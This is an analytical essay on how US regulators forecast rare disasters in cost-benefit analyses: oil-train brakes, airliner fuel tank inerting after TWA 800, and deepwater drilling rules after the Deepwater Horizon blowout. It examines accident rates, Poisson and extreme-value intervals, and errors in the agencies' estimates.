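GAO audited the brake analysis twice. GAO's *Train Braking* (2016) criticized the estimates of the brakes' effects. The Department of Transportation had concluded from computer models of derailments that the brakes would reduce the number of punctured tank cars by almost 20 percent. The railroads' modeling found only a "marginal" benefit. One researcher told GAO that he had tried to reproduce the department's result but could not, because the department had published too little about its method. Seven of the ten experts who commented on the expected business benefits, such as fuel savings, said that the experience used to estimate them might not be representative. The department rejected GAO's recommendations, saying that the auditors lacked sufficient evidence.

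The same audit found that the department had used a single figure for each year's shipments instead of a range. GAO's *2015 Electronically Controlled Pneumatic Brake Rule* (2017) repeated this finding and explained that if shipments turn out lower or higher than that figure, the benefits of the brakes will also differ, but the analysis does not show by how much. GAO had recommended that the department present several scenarios.

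PHMSA could have published a range for 2015 traffic from projections it already had. Its draft projected 898,500 carloads, and the industry forecast that replaced it projected 1,119,000. The actual figure, 1,013,851, was almost exactly halfway between them. But the range would not have reflected the uncertainty in derailments. Multiplying the two projections by the forecast derailment rate gives 9.6 and 11.9 derailments, a much narrower range than chance alone produces. A reader who took these as limits would have thought that 9 derailments disproved the forecast.

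The second audit, requested by Senator John Thune, compared PHMSA's forecasts for 2015 and 2016 with preliminary data. Every figure GAO could compare was lower than forecast. For example, PHMSA had expected about seven injuries over the two years, and the data showed one. GAO declined to draw a firm conclusion because the data could still change and the forecast covered twenty years.

The injury figures are a poor test of the forecast because injuries come in clusters and so do not follow a Poisson distribution. Nine of the 15 deaths and injuries from crude oil and ethanol derailments between 2006 and 2016 happened in 2009, and most years had none.

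### The 2017 revision

PHMSA repeated its original calculation of the derailment rate with data from 2012 to 2016. There were 31 derailments in 4.19 million carloads:

31 / 4,194 thousand carloads = 0.00739 per thousand carloads

The new derailment rate is 30.5 percent lower than the old rate of 0.010636, as PHMSA says when it introduces the new rate. Later in the same analysis, PHMSA wrongly says the rate fell by 54 percent. It may have mislabeled the fall in the number of derailments. Over twenty years, the old rate and traffic imply 278 derailments, while the new rate and the lower of two new traffic forecasts imply 127, which is 54 percent fewer.

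PHMSA credited the lower rate partly to more frequent track inspections by railroads, more trackside detectors and extra federal inspections on crude oil routes. It also thought that its emergency orders and the 2015 rule might have helped improve safety, so the lower rate did not necessarily show that the country needed less regulation. The brake requirement could not have helped, because it would not have taken effect until 2021 for some trains and 2023 for the rest.

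For traffic, PHMSA followed GAO's advice and used more than one forecast. The high forecast came from a regression, a straight line fitted to past data, that related crude oil carloads to domestic oil production:

crude oil carloads = −335,732 + 118.75 × production in thousands of barrels a day

PHMSA had only seven years of data for this line, which already fit poorly by the end of that period. It gives 466,000 carloads for 2016, when the actual number was 293,000. Commenters complained that the forecast was too high. For the low forecast, PHMSA assumed that crude oil traffic goes through booms and busts, since railroads can reach a new oil field before anyone builds a pipeline to it. This forecast held crude shipments at their five-year average of 417,477 carloads. With ethanol included, its total is about 20 percent lower than the high forecast's. PHMSA added a third scenario in which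 crude oil traffic shrank to 120,000 carloads a year and never recovered.

The average spill since 2006 had also fallen to 71,358 gallons, and PHMSA reduced it further because railroads were replacing their oldest tank cars. It assumed that each type of car would derail in proportion to its share of the fleet. The oldest cars, 40.4 percent of the fleet, would spill the full average. A newer type without an outer steel jacket (28.4 percent) would spill 14.9 percent less, and the same type with a jacket (31.1 percent) would spill 45.9 percent less. The weighted average is about 58,100 gallons.

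With the high traffic forecast, ordinary derailments in 2018 would then cost

0.007391 × 949.6 thousand carloads × 58,137 gallons × $200 = $81.6 million

plus about $2.2 million for deaths and injuries. The original analysis had put the spills of a single year at about $200 million. PHMSA kept the $200 a gallon, although one commenter asked it to update the figure.

PHMSA also lowered its estimate of the share of punctures the brakes would prevent, from 19.7 percent to 14.0 percent. Tests had revealed a slight delay in the brakes' signal, and the agency had found errors in its own weighting of the results.

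The table compares the forecasts over twenty years, with costs and benefits discounted at 7 percent. The number of derailments is the number of carloads multiplied by the derailment rate per carload.

| Forecast | Carloads | Expected derailments | Cost of the brakes | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, low estimate | 26.1 million | 278 | $492 million | $470 million | $0.96 |
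| 2017, high traffic | 21.1 million | 156 | $492 million | $198 million | $0.40 |
| 2017, low traffic | 17.2 million | 127 | $376 million | $131 million | $0.35 |
| 2017, continued decline | 11.4 million | 84 | $275 million | $94 million | $0.34 |

Uncertainty in traffic, which had concerned GAO most, turned out to matter little to the decision. Fewer trains mean fewer accidents to prevent but also fewer cars and locomotives to equip, so costs and benefits fall together. The benefit per dollar is nearly the same in all three new scenarios.

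### Five disasters become four

Only the high estimate included high-consequence events. PHMSA kept the minimum of one and the most likely number of two, and lowered the maximum from five to four because it now expected fewer carloads:

5 × 21.1 million / 26.1 million = 4.04

The average number of events therefore fell from 2.67 to (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.33, a drop of 12.5 percent. PHMSA ran the simulation 80,000 times, in eight rounds of 10,000, and found that the damage fell by about 12 percent.

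The arithmetic is right, but the adjustment is inconsistent. If disasters are proportional to traffic, the whole distribution should shrink by a fifth, not just its upper end, and the average should be about 2.2. A train also normally has to derail before it can cause a disaster of this kind, so their number should fall with the derailment rate. PHMSA applied this reasoning to ordinary deaths and injuries but not to high-consequence events. Applying it to those events too would have lowered the average from 2.67 to about 1.5.

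PHMSA also changed its high estimate from the 95th percentile of the simulation in 2015 to the average in 2017. The agency did not draw attention to this, but its figures show it. The average damage in the 2015 simulation was $140 million a year, or $2.8 billion over twenty years, which is 22 percent of the $12.6 billion at the 95th percentile. When PHMSA restated the 2015 estimate for comparison, the high benefit of the brakes fell from $1,114 million to $613 million. The part above the low estimate fell from $644 million to $143 million, which is also 22 percent of the earlier figure.

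The average also makes the original rule look worse. If disasters on average add only 22 percent of what they add at the 95th percentile, the average benefit of the whole 2015 rule falls short of its cost by about $1.1 billion, rather than the $310 million that the triangular distribution alone suggested:

$912 million + 0.22 × $1,993 million = $1,350 million, against a cost of $2,482 million

### The repeal and the missing benefits

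On December 4, 2017, the Department of Transportation determined that the brake requirement was not justified, and PHMSA removed it on September 25, 2018. The agency did not ask for public comment on the repeal. It said that the public had already commented on the revised analysis, and that the determination left it no discretion to keep the requirement. It estimated that the brakes' costs would exceed their benefits in all three scenarios, by $181 million to $294 million at a 7 percent discount rate.

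One of these figures was wrong. In December 2018 the Associated Press reported that the analysis had left out some of the benefits, and PHMSA's own tables show the error. In the high-traffic case, PHMSA estimated that the brakes would prevent $62.5 million in damage from ordinary derailments and $78.2 million from disasters. The summary, which the agency copied into the repeal, lists only the $78.2 million as damage prevented. The omitted benefit is $117.6 million before discounting.

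Costs still exceed benefits after correcting the mistake. The total benefit rises from $198 million to $260 million, but the cost is $492 million. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is $367 million and the cost is $524 million.

The switch from the 95th percentile to the average had a larger effect. If PHMSA had kept its 2015 definition of the high estimate and included the missing $62.5 million, the high benefit would have been somewhat over $500 million, slightly more than the cost. The brakes would have failed the cost-benefit test in the low case and passed it in the high case, as in 2015. This would still have been a weak argument for requiring them, but the agency could not have said that they failed the test in every scenario.

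The corrected figures also cast doubt on PHMSA's explanation that the change since 2015 came mainly from expecting fewer carloads. Between the restated 2015 analysis and the corrected 2017 one, the high estimate of the benefit fell by 58 percent, while expected carloads fell by only 19 percent. The lower derailment rate, smaller spills and less effective brakes also reduced the benefit. The spread of dynamic braking, in which the locomotives' motors slow the train, reduced it further because it left less fuel and wheel wear for the new brakes to save.

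In a February 2023 letter to the department, the environmental law organization Earthjustice (2023) said it had asked the government to withdraw the repeal and its supporting analyses and to prepare a new analysis. In January 2025, in a different case, a federal appeals court struck down PHMSA's rule allowing railroads to carry liquefied natural gas in tank cars because the agency had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. The judgment therefore did not settle how to forecast derailments.

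### Waiting for a disaster

None of the 59 derailments from 2006 to 2016 was a high-consequence event. Trains that have derailed since then include three carrying ethanol, at Graettinger, Iowa (2017), Fort Worth, Texas (2019), and Raymond, Minnesota (2023), and two carrying crude oil, at Doon, Iowa (2018), and Custer, Washington (2020). Some of these derailments caused large fires or spills, but none of the five killed anyone.

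The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 cost the railroad more than $1 billion, which is in the range PHMSA had in mind for a high-consequence event. It doesn't count toward the forecast because PHMSA forecast only crude oil and ethanol accidents, while this train carried mixed freight and the chemical that caused most of the alarm was vinyl chloride. An analyst forecasting disasters across all hazardous freight would have to include it, along with many more carloads.

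If 2026 ends without a high-consequence event, twelve of the forecast's twenty years will have passed without one. PHMSA's average of 2.67 events in twenty years is equivalent to 1.6 in twelve, which gives a chance of none of e^(−1.6), or 20 percent. A clean record would therefore be mild evidence that PHMSA expected too many events. Someone who initially considered PHMSA's average and one a fifth as large equally likely should still give PHMSA's average a probability of 22 percent after twelve years without an event.

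Even this overstates the evidence, because it assumes that the trains ran and derailed as often as PHMSA forecast. In 2015 and 2016 there were only 54 percent as many derailments as expected. If that continued, and a constant share of derailments become disasters, the expected number of disasters over the twelve years would be 0.87. The chance of having none would then be 42 percent, even if PHMSA was right about how often a derailment turns into a disaster.

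None of the 59 derailments became a disaster, so by the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of derailments that do is 3 in 59. At that limit, the 156 derailments in the 2017 high-traffic forecast would include about 8 disasters. The Jeffreys prior gives an estimate of 1.3. PHMSA's revised average of 2.33 is higher than that estimate but well below 8.

PHMSA's simulation assumes at least one disaster during the forecast period, so a clean record cannot strictly contradict it until that period ends, in 2034 for the original analysis and 2037 for the revision. As years pass without a disaster, the simulation still requires at least one in the time that remains. Under a Poisson forecast, a decade without a disaster would leave the expected number for the remaining years unchanged, or lower it if the analyst also updated the rate.

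## Airliner fuel tanks: a few explosions and a growing fleet

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, New York, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that fuel vapor had ignited in the center wing tank, which sits in the fuselage between the wings. Investigators could not be certain what ignited the vapor, but the most likely cause was a short circuit that sent excess voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring.

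The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, first tried to eliminate the sparks. SFAR 88, a regulation in the agency's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction, and Maintenance* (2001), required manufacturers to show that their fuel tank designs ruled out anything that could ignite the vapor. In the *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report*, a working group of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC), with members from industry and foreign regulators, recommended going further, with a single regulation covering both sparks and flammable vapor.

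FAA dealt with the vapor in a second rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), which it proposed in November 2005 and adopted in July 2008. The rule let companies choose their method, but FAA based its cost estimates on inerting, which replaces some of the oxygen in the tank with nitrogen so that the vapor cannot burn. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Boeing's system takes air from the engines, separates out the nitrogen and pipes it into the center tank.

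### Three explosions and four rates

Fuel tank explosions had damaged or destroyed 18 airplanes since 1960, but the FAA based its accident rate on only three: TWA 800, a Philippine Airlines 737 in Manila in 1990, and a Thai Airlines 737 in Bangkok in 2001. The two 737s exploded on the ground, and nine people died in total. All three airplanes had heated center wing tanks, which sit above air conditioning equipment that warms the fuel, creating more vapor.

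By the end of 2005, airplanes with heated tanks had flown about 430 million hours, or 143 million for each explosion. In its proposal, FAA had assumed one explosion per 60 million hours. Most of the airlines that commented, and Airbus, asked for one per 140 million, and some cited a review by the MITRE Corporation, a research organization, that gave one per 160 million. FAA rejected MITRE's figure because it included airplanes without heated tanks. Boeing suggested one per 100 million, and FAA adopted that.

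Three accidents are too few to establish which of these rates is right. The FAA's final rate equals three explosions in 300 million hours. The exact 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77, so the true rate could be anywhere from one per 485 million hours to one per 34 million. All four rates are well inside that range.

The Air Transport Association (ATA), which represented US airlines, objected to counting only flight hours because two of the explosions had happened on the ground. Including ground time would have lowered the rate by about 16 percent. FAA replied that including it would also have increased the projected exposure by the same proportion, leaving the forecast unchanged. FAA was right, as long as airplanes keep spending the same share of their time on the ground.

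Airbus argued that its airplanes were safer, since all three explosions had been in older Boeing designs. The FAA answered that Airbus also put air conditioning equipment under the center tank and electric pumps inside it, and that the Airbus fleet had flown far fewer hours. The agency applied the same rate to both manufacturers.

### Thirty-five years of flying

The forecast covered 2008 to 2042. FAA started with the existing passenger airplanes with heated tanks and added those that manufacturers would build through 2017, according to its fleet forecast. It assumed that each airplane would fly for 25 years, so the last would retire in 2042. FAA left airplanes built after 2017 for a later analysis.

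FAA expected 2,290 new passenger airplanes to fly 199 million hours. That is about 3,500 hours a year for each airplane, within the range of 3,000 to 4,250 that Boeing reported for its passenger models. Existing airplanes would fly another 166 million hours, including 61 million before airlines installed the new equipment or retired the airplane. After rounding, the total for passenger airplanes was 364 million hours:

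364 million hours × 1 explosion per 100 million hours = 3.64 explosions

New cargo airplanes added only 0.06 expected explosions. In the proposal, FAA had counted airplanes built through 2030 and expected 7.67 explosions in 460 million hours. The lower accident rate alone would have reduced the expected number to 4.6, and the shorter forecast reduced it further to 3.7.

### Correcting the record for an earlier rule

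FAA's estimate of 3.64 explosions excluded the effect of SFAR 88, which had been in force since 2001. All three past explosions happened before manufacturers completed the reviews that SFAR 88 required, so the old accident rate overstated the future risk. FAA assumed that SFAR 88 would prevent half of the expected explosions, leaving 1.82, and also tested reductions of 25 and 75 percent.

The airlines' preferred rate had the opposite problem. Many of the 430 million hours came after TWA 800, when airlines were already fixing ignition sources. Dividing three explosions by all those hours gives a rate that already includes some of the benefit of the fixes, so halving it to account for SFAR 88 counts that benefit twice. Boeing used a lower number of hours per explosion to avoid this, and the FAA calculated that about 170 million of the hours reflected the benefits of the fixes.

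A consistent correction gives these later hours less weight. If the fixes prevent a share e of explosions, an hour flown after them carries only (1 − e) as much risk as an earlier one:

rate without the fixes = explosions / (earlier hours + (1 − e) × later hours)

Suppose that all three explosions came before the 170 million later hours, as Boeing's comments about improvement since 2001 suggest. If the fixes are 50 percent effective, the rate without them is 3 / (260 + 0.5 × 170), or one explosion per 115 million hours. The expected number in the next 364 million hours with the fixes is half of 364 / 115, or 1.58. The table compares this method with FAA's, which used one per 100 million throughout.

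| Explosions prevented by earlier fixes | Corrected rate without the fixes | Future explosions, FAA's rate | Future explosions, corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 per 129 million hours | 2.73 | 2.11 |
| 50% | 1 per 115 million hours | 1.82 | 1.58 |
| 75% | 1 per 101 million hours | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The FAA's rate is right only if the fixes were about 75 percent effective. If they were less effective, the rate is too high, because the later hours without an explosion are then stronger evidence that the underlying rate is low.

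ATA thought that SFAR 88 would prevent 90 percent of explosions, and Airbus suggested 75 to 90 percent. FAA replied that ATA had offered no data. It also listed dangers that the manufacturers' reviews had missed, including a loose screw in an Airbus A320 fuel pump and a Boeing 777 that had flown for more than 30 days with an open vent hole between the center tank and the wheel well. In 2006, a Boeing 727 wing tank that had been modified to prevent sparks exploded on the ground in Bangalore. Sandia National Laboratories considered 50 percent reasonable, and an ARAC working group had changed its estimate from 75 percent to a range of 25 to 75 percent.

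These examples show that the reviews missed some ignition sources, but they don't show what share of explosions the fixes would prevent. FAA's statistical argument was weaker. FAA reported that it could not "statistically reject" 50 percent effectiveness, but it could not have rejected many other values either. If there were one explosion per 100 million hours without the fixes, the chance of going 170 million hours without an explosion would be 18 percent if the fixes did nothing, 43 percent if they were half effective, and 84 percent if ATA was right.

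### The chance of one explosion or more

FAA ran 1,000 Monte Carlo trials to see how the number of explosions could vary around its average. It reported that exactly three explosions occurred in 233 trials. The Poisson formula gives nearly the same answer without a simulation:

P(3) = e^(−3.64) × 3.64³ / 6 = 0.211

This would be 211 trials in 1,000, and random variation in the simulation could explain the difference. The same formula gives the other probabilities, using FAA's rate and the passenger airplanes' hours:

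| Explosions prevented by SFAR 88 | Expected number | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.64 | 3% | 10% | 17% | 70% |
| 25% | 2.73 | 7% | 18% | 24% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.82 | 16% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| 75% | 0.91 | 40% | 37% | 17% | 6% |

When FAA introduced the rule, it said that without remedial measures, explosions would probably destroy four more US airplanes in 35 years and were "virtually certain to occur". This matches the first row, where the chance of at least one explosion is 97 percent. But a baseline should include rules already in force, such as SFAR 88. If SFAR 88 is 50 percent effective, the chance falls to 84 percent, and at ATA's figure of 90 percent, it falls to 31 percent.

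The table treats the accident rate as known. A Jeffreys prior updated on three explosions in 300 million hours allows for uncertainty in the rate. At 50 percent effectiveness, this raises the chance of no explosions only slightly, from 16 to 19 percent, but it raises the chance of five or more from 4 to 11 percent.

### Whether the rule paid for itself

Of the 1.82 expected explosions, 0.30 would occur in the 61 million hours flown without the new equipment. FAA counted the other 1.52 as prevented, but it said elsewhere that the equipment would be 95 percent effective, which would reduce the number prevented to 1.44.

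FAA assumed that 80 percent of explosions would happen in flight, killing 142 people on average, and that the rest would happen on the ground and kill 14. At $5.5 million per life, and including the airplane and other direct losses, the average was

0.8 × $841 million + 0.2 × $115 million = $696 million

FAA added $292 million for lost business, because people fly less for a few months after a major crash. In its proposal, FAA had assumed that every explosion would happen in flight. Several airlines and Airbus objected that only one of the three actual explosions had, and asked FAA to assume one third, which would have cut the average direct loss to $357 million. FAA instead adopted 80 percent, Boeing's calculation of the share of flammable time that airplanes spent in the air. It replied that three accidents were too few to establish a proportion. The reply is reasonable, because even if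 the true share were 80 percent, there would be a 10 percent chance of at most one in three happening in flight. But FAA based its accident rate on the same three accidents.

The costs were $1,012 million at a 7 percent discount rate and $1,509 million at 3 percent. This table shows the benefits at $5.5 million per life, with the net benefit in parentheses:

| Explosions prevented by SFAR 88 | Benefit at 7% | Benefit at 3% |
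|---|---|---|
| 25% | $989 million (−$23 million) | $1,658 million (+$149 million) |
| 50% | $657 million (−$355 million) | $1,141 million (−$368 million) |
| 75% | $330 million (−$682 million) | $517 million (−$992 million) |

FAA also tried values of $3 million and $8 million per life. Benefits exceeded costs in only three of the 18 combinations, all of which assumed that SFAR 88 would prevent 25 percent of explosions. At a 7 percent discount rate and $5.5 million per life, the rule's benefits exceeded its costs on average only if SFAR 88 prevented less than about 23 percent of explosions.

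The dispute over the accident rate also affected the result. If FAA had kept a rate of one explosion per 60 million hours and changed nothing else, the central benefit would have been $1,095 million, more than the cost. With the airlines' rate of one per 140 million hours, it would have been $469 million.

FAA adopted the rule anyway and said the benefits justified the costs. It emphasized the range of possible outcomes and put the chance that benefits would exceed costs at 26 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. A rough check gives a similar figure. Preventing the expected 1.52 explosions was worth $657 million after discounting, or $432 million each, so the rule would have to prevent 2.3 average explosions to cover its cost. The Poisson chance of three or more is 20 percent, and two could be enough if one would have happened early or involved a larger airplane.

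The FAA also pointed out that preventing one crash of an airplane with 190 people on board by 2012 would pay for the whole rule. But it expected retrofits to begin only in 2010, and airlines had until 2014 to modify half their airplanes, so most of the fleet would have been unprotected in the years up to 2012.

Some commenters said FAA had ignored a new danger to maintenance workers, who can suffocate in nitrogen. An industry working group had predicted 24 to 81 such deaths between 2005 and 2020, while FAA's figures imply that the rule would save about 177 lives over 35 years. FAA rejected the prediction because it relied on accidents from unrelated workplaces, including a nursing home. It left these deaths out of its costs, reasoning that they would happen only if someone broke existing safety rules. Yet it counted maintenance errors, which also break rules, as a reason to expect explosions.

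The European aviation regulator assessed the same measure and recommended the equipment for newly built airplanes (EASA 2005). By 2008 the regulator had not decided whether older airplanes needed it. By the FAA's estimates, even a requirement covering only new passenger airplanes would cost $537 million and bring $386 million in benefits.

### The record since 2008

No US airline is known to have lost a covered passenger airplane to a fuel tank explosion from 2008 through 2025. Under the FAA's projections, these airplanes would have flown roughly 250 million hours by then, about 100 million of them in airplanes built after 2008. The actual total is probably lower because airlines flew much less during the COVID-19 pandemic.

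By the rule of three, 250 million hours without an explosion give a 95 percent upper limit of one explosion per 83 million hours. The old rate of one per 100 million is below that limit, so this record can't rule it out, even though the new equipment should have made most of those hours much safer.

The clean record is also weak evidence in the dispute over SFAR 88's effectiveness. If SFAR 88 prevented half of explosions and the new equipment prevented 95 percent of the rest, the expected number through 2025 would be about 0.35, with a 70 percent chance of none. If SFAR 88 prevented 90 percent, as ATA claimed, the chance of none would be 93 percent. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely should now give ATA's a probability of 57 percent.

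Airbus had claimed that the earlier fixes already cut the risk to about one explosion per billion hours, the usual target for critical airplane systems. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, airlines would have to fly 3 billion hours without the new equipment and have no explosions. That is about eight times the hours the FAA expected the covered passenger airplanes to fly by 2042.

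## Deepwater wells: a rate taken from one blowout

The agency that regulated US offshore drilling had only one disaster from which to estimate an accident rate, compared with the FAA's three explosions. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. The blowout, or uncontrolled release from a well, caused the largest accidental marine oil spill in history.

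On October 14, 2010, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), part of the Department of the Interior, published new drilling requirements in the Federal Register as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Three requirements accounted for 95 percent of the cost. Companies had to install two mechanical barriers, in addition to cement, in the final section of well casing, and test the casing for leaks by lowering the pressure inside it. They also had to keep a remotely operated vehicle ready to close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the wellhead that can seal the well in an emergency.

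### The forecast

BOEMRE counted one catastrophic blowout in the 4,123 deepwater wells that companies had drilled in the Gulf. It expected them to drill 160 more a year:

4,123 wells per blowout / 160 wells per year = 25.8 years per blowout

BOEMRE rounded this to "once every 26 years". It put the cost of a catastrophic spill at $16.3 billion:

$16.3 billion / 25.8 years = $632 million a year

The published figure is $631 million; the difference is due to rounding. The rule would cost $183 million a year, so it had to prevent 183/631, or 29 percent, of the expected loss to pay for itself. BOEMRE had found no studies of how well the new measures worked and asked the public for evidence. It never claimed that the measures would prevent 29 percent of the loss. It said it had decided, as a matter of policy, to adopt any reasonable measure against another such spill.

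As with the oil trains, costs and benefits both scale with activity, so it is simpler to compare them per well. Dividing $16.3 billion by 4,123 gives an expected loss of $3.95 million per well. The rule added about $1.42 million to the cost of a deepwater well drilled from a mobile rig, so it had to prevent 36 percent of blowouts at those wells to break even. For a well drilled from a fixed platform, which cost only $170,000 more, 4 percent was enough. This assumes that both kinds of well are equally dangerous, which a single blowout can't establish.

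BOEMRE based the frequency of disasters on Deepwater Horizon but based its $16.3 billion cost figure on earlier spills, including spills from tankers and pipelines. It warned readers not to treat that figure as an estimate for Deepwater Horizon. The figure covered environmental damage, cleanup, containment and lost oil, but not harm to health or property values.

BOEMRE noted that companies were already adopting some of the measures voluntarily, so the rule probably cost less than $183 million. Those measures would also have made blowouts less likely without the rule, but BOEMRE did not lower its baseline rate of one blowout in 26 years to reflect this. According to GAO, the government lowered its cost estimate to about $131 million a year in the final 2012 rule. With the same expected loss, the rule would have needed to prevent 21 percent of blowouts to break even.

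### How little one event says

The exact 95 percent Poisson interval for a count of one runs from 0.0253 to 5.57. Dividing 25.8 years by these limits gives the interval for the time between disasters:

25.8 / 5.57 = 4.6 years

25.8 / 0.0253 = about 1,020 years

The expected annual loss therefore lies between $16 million and $3.5 billion. The table shows the rule's annual net benefit at the two limits and at BOEMRE's estimate, depending on the share of blowouts that the rule prevents:

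| Share of blowouts prevented | One in 4.6 years | One in 26 years | One in 1,020 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$169 million | −$120 million | −$181 million |
| 30% | +$872 million | +$6 million | −$178 million |
| 60% | +$1,926 million | +$196 million | −$173 million |
| 100% | +$3,333 million | +$448 million | −$167 million |

At the high rate, the rule pays for itself if it prevents 5 percent of disastrous blowouts, but at the low rate it loses money even if it prevents all of them. A perfect rule would break even at one disaster every 89 years, which is the $16.3 billion cost of a disaster divided by the rule's $183 million annual cost. The record doesn't exclude a lower rate, because at one disaster every 89 years there would still have been a 25 percent chance of at least one in the first 4,123 wells.

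### An estimate from the sizes of spills

Small spills are common, and analysts can use them to estimate how often very large ones happen. In *Catastrophic Oil Spill Analysis*, Ji, Johnson and Wikel (2014) applied extreme value theory to spills from 1964 to 2012 on the whole US outer continental shelf, the seabed beyond state waters. They defined a catastrophic spill as one of more than a million barrels. A 2021 paper from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), one of BOEMRE's successor agencies, describes the calculation (*Progress of the Oil Spill Risk Analysis (OSRA) Model and Its Applications*).

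The first step is to take the largest spill of each year and discard the rest, which leaves 49 numbers. The largest values from many independent observations tend to follow a family of curves called the generalized extreme value distribution, much as averages tend to follow the normal distribution. The probability that a year's largest spill is no bigger than x is

F(x) = exp(−[1 + γ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/γ))

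The location μ sets the curve's position, the scale σ its width, and the shape γ how quickly its upper tail declines. Ji and his co-authors estimated μ = 2.442, σ = 0.839 and γ = −0.073. These values apply to the base-10 logarithm of the volume in barrels, so μ corresponds to 10^2.442, or 277 barrels. With these parameters, the largest spill of a typical year is about 560 barrels.

A million barrels is 10^6, so x is 6:

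(6 − 2.442) / 0.839 = 4.241

1 − 0.073 × 4.241 = 0.6904

0.6904^(1/0.073) = 0.00625

F(6) = e^(−0.00625) = 0.9938

The chance of a catastrophic spill in any year is the remaining 0.62 percent. Its reciprocal, about 160 years, is the return period, the average time between spills of that size. The published figure is 165 years, and rounding in the parameters explains part of the difference. The 95 percent interval runs from 41 years to more than 500. The 2021 paper gives no exact upper limit because 49 years of data provide little evidence about longer periods.

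A return period of 165 years is an average, so the country could have a catastrophic spill much sooner. At that rate, the chance of at least one is 15 percent over 26 years and 63 percent over 165 years.

The curve contains no information about geology or engineering. Its negative shape parameter implies a maximum possible spill of about 86 trillion barrels, far more oil than the world's proven reserves. The method also assumes that catastrophic blowouts follow the same curve as leaks of a few hundred barrels. If deepwater blowouts have different causes, the many small spills provide little evidence about them, and the published interval doesn't account for that uncertainty.

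### Why the two answers differ

The two intervals overlap from 41 years to at least 500. BOEMRE's estimate of 26 years is outside the interval from the spill sizes, but 165 years is well inside the interval from the single blowout.

Part of the difference comes from how each method measures exposure. One catastrophe in 49 calendar years would give an interval of 49 years. BOEMRE got 26 years because it counted wells, and at its forecast pace companies would drill another 4,123 in that time. The spill-size method counts every year equally, although companies drilled few deepwater wells in the 1960s, so its interval may be too long for an industry that now drills in deep water routinely.

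The rest comes from how each method treats the blowout. It is the whole numerator in BOEMRE's calculation but only one of 49 points in the spill-size calculation, where the other 48 lower the fitted curve. That curve implies only 0.3 catastrophic spills in the 49 years, so by that estimate the one that happened was moderately bad luck.

Lubetkin (2025), in *What Are the Odds?*, dealt with the exposure problem by refitting the extreme value model to Gulf spills from 1964 to 2024. She replaced calendar years with 61 equal blocks of oil production and found a return period of 107 blocks. Companies should produce about 39 more blocks from 2025 to 2050:

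1 − e^(−39/107) = 0.31

Her conference abstract states this as a 30 percent chance of a catastrophic spill. At a rate of 39 blocks in 26 years, 107 blocks would take about 71 years.

| Method | Years between disasters | Expected annual loss | Share the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blowout in 4,123 wells | 26 | $631 million | 29% |
| Largest spill in each year | 165 | $99 million | More than 100% |
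| Largest spill in each block of production | 71 | $229 million | 80% |

The table uses BOEMRE's estimate of $16.3 billion per spill throughout, although the agency's hypothetical spill may not match the million-barrel definition. On these figures, whether the rule could have paid for itself depends on the statistical method. It also depends heavily on the cost per spill. By the end of 2018, BP had put its own losses from the disaster at $67 billion. Some of this was penalties, which are transfers rather than losses to society. But if the true social cost were that high, a perfect rule would pay for itself even with one disaster in 366 years.

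### Counting after a disaster

On April 19, 2010, BOEMRE's method would have given a blowout rate of zero and an expected loss of zero, so no drilling rule could have passed a cost-benefit test. A day later, it would have given a rate of one disaster in 26 years, though the wells were no more dangerous than before.

The earlier zero was clearly wrong, since by the rule of three the clean record was compatible with a disaster every 8.6 years at the forecast pace of drilling. The later figure has the opposite bias. Suppose a regulator always waits for the first disaster and then divides one by the number of wells drilled so far. If the true probability per well is p, the average of all the estimates the regulator could get is

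p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For p = 1/4,123, the average estimate is 8.3 times the true rate. A few very early disasters produce enormous estimates and account for much of the excess. The median estimate is only 1.44 times the true rate.

No simple correction solves this. Leaving out the accident that ended the count removes the bias, but since there was only one accident, the estimate goes back to zero. An interval designed for counts that stop at the first event runs from 7.0 to about 1,020 years, which is only slightly narrower than the previous interval.

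Bayesian statisticians would object that the reason for stopping the count doesn't matter. One disaster in 4,123 wells is the same evidence about the rate whether the regulator planned to stop at the disaster or at that number of wells. They would be right, but their estimate depends on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate goes from one disaster in 52 years the day before the blowout to one in 17 the day after. It would move less with a prior based on many hazardous industries, including those that have never had a disaster. Such a prior would also correct for regulators rarely calculating these rates for industries where nothing has gone wrong.

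Spill volumes are even more sensitive to the choice of dates. Deepwater Horizon released more than 8.5 times as much oil as all offshore operations on the outer continental shelf had spilled in the previous 46 years. Adding 2010 to the record therefore raises the average annual volume about ninefold. BOEM's *Update of Occurrence Rates for Offshore Oil Spills* gives the average and median spill sizes twice, with records ending in 2009 and in 2010, so that readers can see the effect of that one spill. BOEMRE could have done the same with its accident rate.

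The bias shrinks as companies drill more wells without a disaster. No well in US federal waters is known to have caused another catastrophic spill since 2010. If companies had drilled 160 deepwater wells a year over the next 16 years, the record would be one blowout in 6,683 wells, or one in 42 years. That rate probably still overstates today's risk, because the later wells were subject to stricter rules. But 16 years without a catastrophic spill are only weak evidence against BOEMRE's original estimate, because there would be a 54 percent chance of such a run even if that estimate were correct.

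### The disaster drops out of the later rules

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over safety regulation from BOEMRE, published a broader well control rule in April 2016. It covered well design, cementing, blowout preventers and equipment for containing a spill on the seabed. BSEE expected the rule to cost the industry $890 million over ten years and bring $1.5 billion in benefits (Insurance Journal, 2016).

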